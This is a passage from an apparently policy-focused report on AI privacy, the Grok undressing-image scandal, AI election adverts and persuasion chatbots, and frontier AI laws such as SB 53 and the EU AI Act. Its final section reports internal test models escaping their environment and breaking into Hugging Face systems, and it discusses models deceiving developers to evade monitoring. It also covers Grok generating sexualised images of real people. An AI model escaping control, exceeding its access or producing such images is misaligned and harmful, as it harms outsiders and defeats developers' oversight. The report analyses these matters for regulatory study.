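GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. VaultGemma averaged 43 per cent for factual accuracy on AI topics and 40 per cent on science, compared with 52 and 50 per cent for Gemma 3. Private training does not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used an older training recipe.

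The guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. If someone's address appears in five sequences, the guaranteed limit on the change in the odds rises from a factor of 7.4 to about 22,000, which is too high to offer much protection. Differential privacy also wouldn't protect Ben from Ann, because a model can still learn from other people's data that people like Ben tend to have a certain illness, and apply that to him.

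A company that trained its main chatbot the way Google trained VaultGemma would give every customer a less accurate product, mostly to protect people who may not be customers. Few buyers would ask for that. Google released VaultGemma mainly to encourage research, and further research may reduce the loss of accuracy enough for companies to offer the privacy guarantee without a law requiring it.

### How far privacy sells

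Some companies have spent a lot of money on privacy that no law required. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle. The phone encrypts the request and sends it to one of Apple's servers, which is meant to use the data only to answer the request and then delete it. Apple says that even its own staff cannot see the data. It publishes the servers' software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and a phone will not send data to a server unless that server's software is publicly listed.

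In November 2025 Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, for some AI features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models in a sealed part of Google's data centres, and Google says nobody at the company can see the data there.

These systems are the best evidence that privacy can come by default. Each company accepted technical limits on what it could do with its customers' data, and those limits are harder to reverse quietly than a promise in a privacy policy. Companies also have a clear commercial reason to accept such limits, because an assistant is more useful if it can read someone's messages, and many people will not allow that unless they trust the company.

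Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it loses little by not studying its customers' requests. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, has used private computing for some features but still trains on ordinary Gemini chats. Neither company's private computing protects people whose words a developer collected from the web.

King and colleagues list smaller efforts too. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, keeps no record of conversations with its chatbot. OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats, which they delete sooner and do not use for training. People with a powerful enough computer can also run a model at home without sending their conversations to anyone. These options mainly benefit people who already know enough to look for them.

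Bad publicity can work faster than any of this. In 2025 OpenAI let search engines list conversations that users had chosen to share, and some users were shocked to find theirs in Google's results. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. But people cannot look through a training set as they could those search results.

It is hard to tell how much privacy people would choose if they understood what they were getting. In 2017 the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker reported an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the offer of a free pizza made students much more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses, even students who said they cared about privacy. This may mean that they didn't care very much, but they also gave up some of their friends' privacy as well as their own.

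A change Apple made in 2021 is evidence to the contrary. iPhone apps could previously track people across other companies' apps and websites unless users turned tracking off in the settings. Apple began to require each app to ask first, and most people said no. Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. More people refused tracking because they were asked plainly and lost nothing by refusing, not because they had suddenly become more interested in privacy.

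Meta did not choose this. Apple controls which apps can run on an iPhone, so it could compel Meta much as a boiler insurer could compel a factory owner. A private company with that much power may also use it for its own benefit. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for introducing the rule in a way the authority considered unfair, especially to smaller publishers.

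### What compulsion changed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers anyone who decides why and how to use personal data about people in the EU. Article 25 requires "data protection by design and by default". "By design" means an organisation must build in safeguards from the start, taking into account the risks, the cost and the available technology. "By default" means its presets must limit the data it collects, uses, keeps and reveals to what each purpose needs. The phrase has a different meaning in the wider dispute about AI. Breaking Article 25 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

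Regulators have used privacy law against default settings. In September 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the app had made teenagers' accounts public by default in 2020. But TikTok had made the accounts of under-16s private before the inquiry began, so the fine mostly punished a practice it had dropped.

Gmail offers a rough comparison between places with different laws. *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Google turns on Gmail's AI features by default in the United States, but leaves them off in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland. The company and the product are the same, so the law is the most likely reason for the difference. However, turning on these features doesn't necessarily mean training AI on people's emails. Google says that Gemini doesn't learn directly from people's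 inboxes, according to *Gemini could be poking through your emails* (Hively, 2026).

The best-known European case against an AI developer ended badly for the regulator. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban on the service. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy about a month later, after adding clearer notices, a form for objecting to training and an age check. That April it also gave users everywhere a switch to keep their new chats out of training. OpenAI might have added the switch eventually anyway, but the ban probably made it do so sooner.

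In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced in December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The next day, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) concluded that the ruling had overturned the substance of the decision. The court's full reasoning, published in May, was narrower. PPC Land explains that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI and did not find the company innocent.

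The GDPR normally gives the leading role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office. This spares companies from answering to dozens of regulators at once, but it also means that Ireland, a small country, supervises many of the world's largest technology companies. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, but it had set one up in Ireland by the time Italy reached its decision.

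PPC Land and the Cross-Border Data Forum both call this the only case of its kind, but they overlook a €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. Still, two fines in more than three years, one of them annulled, are little threat to companies of this size.

Regulators have achieved more by stopping practices than by fining companies for them. In June 2024 Meta postponed a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to. Meta began the training in May 2025, with clearer notices and a simpler way to object, and a German court refused to stop it. In August 2024 the commission took X, Elon Musk's social network, to the High Court for training Grok, xAI's chatbot, on Europeans' posts. According to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*, the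 commission had never used that power before, and X agreed within weeks to stop permanently. The agreement covered only posts from that May to August, and in April 2025 the commission opened a wider inquiry into whether X had used public posts lawfully.

AI agents have since made the question more pressing, because people can give them access to email and direct messages. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reported that in November 2026 X suspended training AI models on information its agent had gathered about other people. On 4 December the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had planned to train on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. After a few weeks of talks, all of them promised not to.

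This is the clearest test so far of what AI companies do with private data when they expect to be free to use it. Several meant to train on messages from people who had never agreed to it and probably didn't know that an agent was reading them. A regulator stopped the companies without imposing a fine, though they knew it could. Neither customers nor fear for their reputations had stopped them. The regulator did not name the companies, and its statement does not show whether their promises also protect people outside Europe.

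Even so, the GDPR has not made companies ask permission before training on ordinary chats. In the same statement, the Data Protection Commission reminded people of their right to opt out. Companies usually rely on a legal basis called "legitimate interest". It lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a genuine purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. European regulators accepted in December 2024 that this could cover AI training in some cases.

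In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to recognise AI development as a possible legitimate interest. The proposal gave people an unconditional right to object and allowed some sensitive data to remain in training sets if removing it would take disproportionate effort. It also narrowed the definition of personal data. Supporters wanted to give European developers clearer rules. But a right to object does little for people who don't know their data is in a training set, and most of those who do know will keep the default setting.

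The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete AI systems built with improperly collected personal data, a penalty that would hurt a developer much more than a small fine. But King and colleagues found that by 2025 the agency had not imposed this penalty on any large developer of language models.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. Grok then published the result on X. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users worked from ordinary photos people had put online. Musk drew attention to the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini.

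The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 per cent, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made just over 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classified 12,995 of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised with the help of AI, then applied that share to all 4.6 million images that Grok had made.

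About 23,000 of the 3 million appeared to show children, which implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (Belanger, 2026) cautioned that the total may be too high. The number of victims is also unknown, because one person may appear in many images and some people may have asked Grok to edit their own photos. But even a tenth of the total would be a very large number for 11 days.

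Many of the victims were not Grok's customers, so they had no subscription to cancel. The customers were getting what they asked for, which gave xAI no reason to stop. Belanger reported that victims who asked Grok to delete an image might be able to sue only in a court of Musk's choosing. Apple and Google could have removed the apps from their stores, as Apple could have done to an app that tracked people without asking, but for days they did not.

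Other developers had taken more care. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests, and Google's image generator prohibits sexually explicit content. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found far less visible abuse of these tools and suggested that even basic safeguards can work. Part of the difference may be that Grok published its images on a social network, where researchers could count them. Even so, most large developers seem to have prevented this kind of abuse without being forced to. But one company's failure was enough to harm a great many people, and the least careful developer can likewise matter most in a catastrophe.

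*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In mid-January 2026, while several governments were investigating, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had still found such images on Grok.

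European law already covered much of this. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into whether X had broken the GDPR, including Article 25. A photo of a real person is personal data even if that person has never used X.

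By 3 December the European Commission had not decided its own case against X, although a new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. The Irish regulator talked companies out of training on private messages in only a few weeks, because they had not started and only had to change their plans. Punishing a company for something it has already done requires a legal case that will survive an appeal, and by then other people may have saved copies of the images.

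## Who protects elections and public debate from misuse of AI?

A campaign that buys a fabricated video of its opponent gets the product it wanted, as did the people who asked Grok to undress strangers in photos. Each of those strangers, however, had a strong reason to complain. When a fake misleads voters or makes them doubt genuine recordings, the harm is spread across so many people that hardly anyone has a reason to act. Companies therefore have less commercial reason to protect elections and public debate than to protect safety or privacy.

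Suppose a fake advert costs a campaign $50,000 and does five cents of damage to each of 10 million voters. The total damage is $500,000, ten times what the campaign paid, but no voter would spend even a minute preventing a five-cent loss. Voters also judge political claims less carefully than products they buy for themselves. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter who checks a video gains almost nothing from it.

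When a campaign uses AI to mislead voters, the developer's customer is the campaign, not the voters. Campaigns will pay more for a chatbot that is good at changing people's minds. A candidate who refuses to use such tools may lose to one who uses them, so campaigns, too, have a collective-action problem.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns and political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the November 2026 midterm elections. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, took the figure from the journalism institute Poynter and added that it was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the adverts.

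The most detailed counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It published the first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the third in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

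| Published in 2026 | AI adverts found | Spending on them | Share that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

Disclosure probably fell less steeply than the table suggests. In May the researchers were finding adverts mainly through news reports, obvious deepfakes and searches for disclaimers, which find only labelled adverts. Their staff had barely begun checking other adverts for AI images. The true rate of disclosure may be lower than 27 per cent, because unlabelled adverts are harder to identify.

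Some of these adverts deceived nobody. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns used AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others were plainly satire. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes an elephant with Trump-like hair and a candidate for governor of Georgia who showed his rivals fighting with padded sticks.

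In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an advert in which a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. In Kentucky, an advert showed Congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing colleagues and checking into a hotel with them.

The totals do not show how much of the $187 million was spent on deceptive adverts. In June the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. But Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, said the project catches obvious deepfakes and misses subtler uses of AI, so deceptive adverts probably make up a larger share of its list than of all AI adverts. AI adverts were also a small part of campaign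 advertising. Candidates and groups had spent just under $3 billion on adverts for Congress and governorships by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*. The AI adverts identified by early September amounted to less than 3 per cent of that.

Campaigns have some reason to hold back. Greenwood cites a survey in which 95 per cent of likely voters thought it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Gil (2026), in *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms*, reported that Democrats were warier of a backlash, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that AI adverts can hurt the candidate who uses them. Yet such videos became common within a year. Strategists told The Express Tribune (2026) that AI videos can be persuasive and save time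 and money. Voters who dislike the videos may dislike the other party even more.

### What the technology companies promised in 2024

In February 2024, 20 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI in that year's elections. Seven more joined later. The signatories promised to develop ways to mark and detect AI-made content, assess whether their models could produce election fakes, look for fakes on their platforms, respond appropriately and tell the public what they were doing. The accord covered convincing fake audio, video and images, so it didn't apply to a chatbot that argues for a candidate in text.

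Some AI companies helped limit misuse. OpenAI said that in the month before the 2024 presidential election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and President Biden. A determined user could have gone to a less careful company, but many people who wanted a quick fake probably gave up.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reviewed the accord in early 2025. It found that nobody had set up a way to measure progress or verify companies' reports, which varied widely in detail. As with the White House commitments of 2023, outsiders could not tell how much difference the promise had made.

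The accord's title limited it to 2024, and no comparable promise replaced it for the midterms. In March 2026 Warner (2026), a Democratic senator, asked companies including Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky and Canva for new commitments. He wanted AI tools to attach a record of origin to everything they make, and victims of impersonation to have clear ways to complain. He had asked for action on the accord in May 2024 and was still requesting some of the basics nearly two years later. He still counted the accord and an industry standard for recording where content comes from among the few meaningful protections available.

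### Whether platforms label what they promised to label

The standard Warner mentioned comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An image generator attaches a digitally signed record to its output, and a platform reads the record and shows users a label. This works only if every company along the way cooperates.

In 2025 *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-made test posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30 per cent. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own tools. *The Washington Post* uploaded a single AI-made video to eight platforms. The video carried a record of its origin, but only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, and only in the description.

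Many generators don't mark their output properly to begin with, and a platform can't use a record that the generator never attached. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking. These audits cover different parts of the process, so their results can't be combined into one failure rate.

Labels can also be hard for researchers to use. For *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a team had to scroll through political adverts on Meta and Google looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created", because the companies had left the labels out of the data researchers can download and search. The team's archive ended up with only 71 examples.

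Platforms have little commercial reason to label AI-generated content more carefully. A label may make a popular video less interesting, and a platform that labels carefully may look as if it has more fakes than a careless rival.

### Chatbots that change political opinions

A fake video tries to deceive everyone in the same way, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how well this works.

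Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation shifted people's ratings 41 to 52 per cent more than a message of about 200 words written by the same AI.

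The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive. In one method, a second model predicted which of several replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that one. Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive combination shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among those who initially disagreed.

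Instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, about 30 per cent of the factual claims were inaccurate. A campaign that trains a chatbot only to persuade people may therefore misinform them without intending to.

Well-behaved frontier developers could not prevent this misuse on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training could make a small, openly available model about as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Anyone with modest technical skill can run such a model without asking its developer.

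The other study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, tested support for real candidates. About 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video adverts in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

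These effects are large for political persuasion, but the studies paid people to take part. A real campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot, and those most willing may already support it. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original change remained. In another 2025 study, Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning. But they found that conventional methods were much easier to expand.

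KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that candidates now use AI to contact voters with personalised messages. The British experiments suggest that personalisation may matter less than campaigns hope.

### Why earlier fears mostly did not come true

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden still won the primary. According to *Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024), the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days. It later fined the consultant $6 million and reached a $1 million settlement with a company that had carried the calls, although a jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges.

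Most of this protection came from outside the AI industry. Voters complained, journalists traced the call, state officials investigated, and a regulator applied a 1991 law. Warner concedes in his letter that the call and Russian fakes about a vice-presidential candidate had little effect on the 2024 elections.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* examined 78 known political uses of AI around the world in 2024. Half were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The essay argues that influence operations have more trouble distributing misinformation than making it. AI makes false videos cheaper to produce, but it doesn't supply an audience that trusts whoever posts them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year,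 though this figure excludes any misinformation they missed.

Ordinary campaigning doesn't change many minds either. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that canvassing, phone calls, post and adverts had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in American general elections. If even a skilled campaign with a real candidate has difficulty changing votes, a fake will often have little effect.

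However, the 2024 evidence is already dated. AI video was worse then, and campaigns had spent less than $50,000 on the AI adverts that Wesleyan could find. In late October 2026, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effects of the new adverts were still unknown. A national average can also miss effects in a local race decided by a few hundred votes.

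Public debate is at stake as well as election results. Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's co-directors, told Rogelberg that candidates may spend their time correcting fakes instead of explaining their plans, and that voters may stop believing anything. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans increasingly distrust elite institutions as judges of fact, and that AI makes this worse. This loss of trust would weaken the protection that newspapers and election officials provide. In the United States, these officials also have less help because, as Warner notes, the federal government has abruptly withdrawn resources.

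### Compulsory labels

China has the broadest labelling duty. Since September 2025, companies that generate text, images, audio or video with AI have had to put a hidden marker in the file and add a visible or audible label to content that might confuse people. Platforms must check for the marker and warn users about content that carries it or appears to be AI-made. Removing or forging labels is also forbidden. The rules could make fakes easier to trace, but China's strict state censorship makes them a poor guide to how labels would affect open political debate.

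In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Developers must mark AI-made content in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose it. Obviously artistic or satirical works can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil them. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December to add the markings, so for most well-known tools that duty has applied for only a few days. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

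The United States has no general federal rule for AI in political adverts. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) cites a June count of 31 states with election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 require disclosure, and Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some deepfakes even if they are labelled.

| Place | Main duty | Position in early December 2026 |
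|---|---|---|
| China | Generators label content and platforms check it | In force since September 2025 |
| European Union | Developers mark content and publishers disclose deepfakes | In force since August 2026, with marking by older generators due from 2 December |
| US federal government | Callers need consent to use AI voices in robocalls | In force since February 2024 |
| 28 US states | Political advertisers disclose certain AI content | Enacted, but often limited to a period before an election |
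| Maryland, Minnesota and Texas | Nobody may circulate certain election deepfakes | Enacted, with different exceptions and time limits |

State laws leave large gaps. Kansas and Missouri don't require labels on AI adverts, and *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports such adverts in both states. A bill to require disclosure in Texas passed the state House but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). PolitiFact reports that Texas's ban applies only in the 30 days before an election, and that a political group posted AI videos of Talarico almost six months before the midterms.

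A legal duty may also change little in practice. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes an advert by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, that shows AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, strolling through a park. The advert did not mention AI, although New York law requires such adverts to do so. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August about Blakeman's use of AI, but the advert was still drawing attention in late September. A ruling after the election cannot undo an advert's effect on the vote.

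Labeling a deepfake as fake does not prevent all of the harm. In three experiments, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had read a specific warning that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt.

### Free speech and the limits of a ban

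American courts have been hostile to stronger laws. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advert in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself the "ultimate diversity hire". California then passed a law against materially deceptive election content, and Kohls sued. The law allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of that law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. The First Amendment protects much false political speech, so a state that restricts speech because of its content must show that it has a compelling reason and is using the least restrictive means. Mendez thought California could rely more on people answering false speech with true speech. That month he also struck down a law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because Section 230,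 a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes.

These rulings don't rule out every duty. WashU Law's *Political Media* describes another California law, which requires political committees to state that an advert was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Such a law is easier to defend because it applies to paid advertising and doesn't change the advertiser's message. Minnesota's broader ban survived an early challenge from Kohls, but mostly for procedural reasons, and X has sued separately to challenge it.

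Courts have good reason to be careful with these laws. Politicians would enforce them against their critics and rivals, and a voter may learn something true from an exaggerated fake. But rebutting a fake works better weeks before an election than on the night before, when the candidate has no time to reply. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. A law against faking an official announcement that polling stations have closed would therefore be much more likely to survive in court than one against Paxton's video of Talarico.

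## What binding rules exist, and what have they changed?

State laws on election deepfakes mostly apply to the people who publish them, not to the developers whose models made them. A few newer laws apply directly to frontier developers. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027. These three laws require developers to explain how they will prevent a catastrophe and then to do what they said, but they do not set a level of safety that a model must reach. The European Union's AI Act has covered the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

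### California's SB 53

California law can reach much of the AI industry, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

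These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

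Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Every large developer earns more than that in a day, although penalties for several violations could add up.

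The law is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore does very little for privacy or civic robustness.

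### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The two laws now have largely the same scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York sets a stricter deadline, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

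An earlier version of the RAISE Act required independent audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that this requirement was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The annual audits begin in 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar efforts elsewhere. OpenAI called this federalism in reverse, since a few big states would in effect make the rules for the whole country.

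### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, test the models (including by attacking them), keep them secure and report serious incidents.

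A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

For the first year the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine those that refuse.

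Some of the Act is not yet in force. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on sale in August 2025 comply. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It has postponed its rules for AI inside regulated products, such as toys, to August 2028. These two delays matter more to companies that build and use such systems than to frontier developers.

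### The attack that California's law missed

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together.

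OpenAI had not released the models, so customers had no chance to reject them. The harm happened during development and fell on another company, which is the kind of harm markets are worst at preventing.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
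- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

There are no reports that the attack killed or injured anyone, or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. The last kind of incident is harder to rule out, because it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its controls, what the test was for, and how much the episode revealed about the risk of catastrophe.

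*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The office of state Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether the attack met the threshold, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). A developer also would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt and the theft led to no catastrophe.

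OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, which counts in favour of voluntary action. In August it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but might miss other harm to outsiders. For example, it would probably not cover an agent that knocked a hospital's website offline without reading any private data.

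Without waiting for a new law, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

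Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Governments used public nuisance law against problems such as pollution and blocked roads long before AI regulation existed. General law can therefore sometimes cover harms that a specialised law leaves out. But it does so after the harm has occurred, and OpenAI may still win the lawsuit.

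The EU's rules might have left a similar gap. They apply to models developers put on the European market, so it is uncertain how far they cover a model the public never uses. However, the code of practice calls for developers to manage risks throughout development.

### What the laws have changed so far

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which most of them already did. The Legislature acknowledged this in the law itself and objected only that the reporting was not consistent or sufficient at every company. More importantly, the law makes it illegal for these developers to violate the frameworks they publish.

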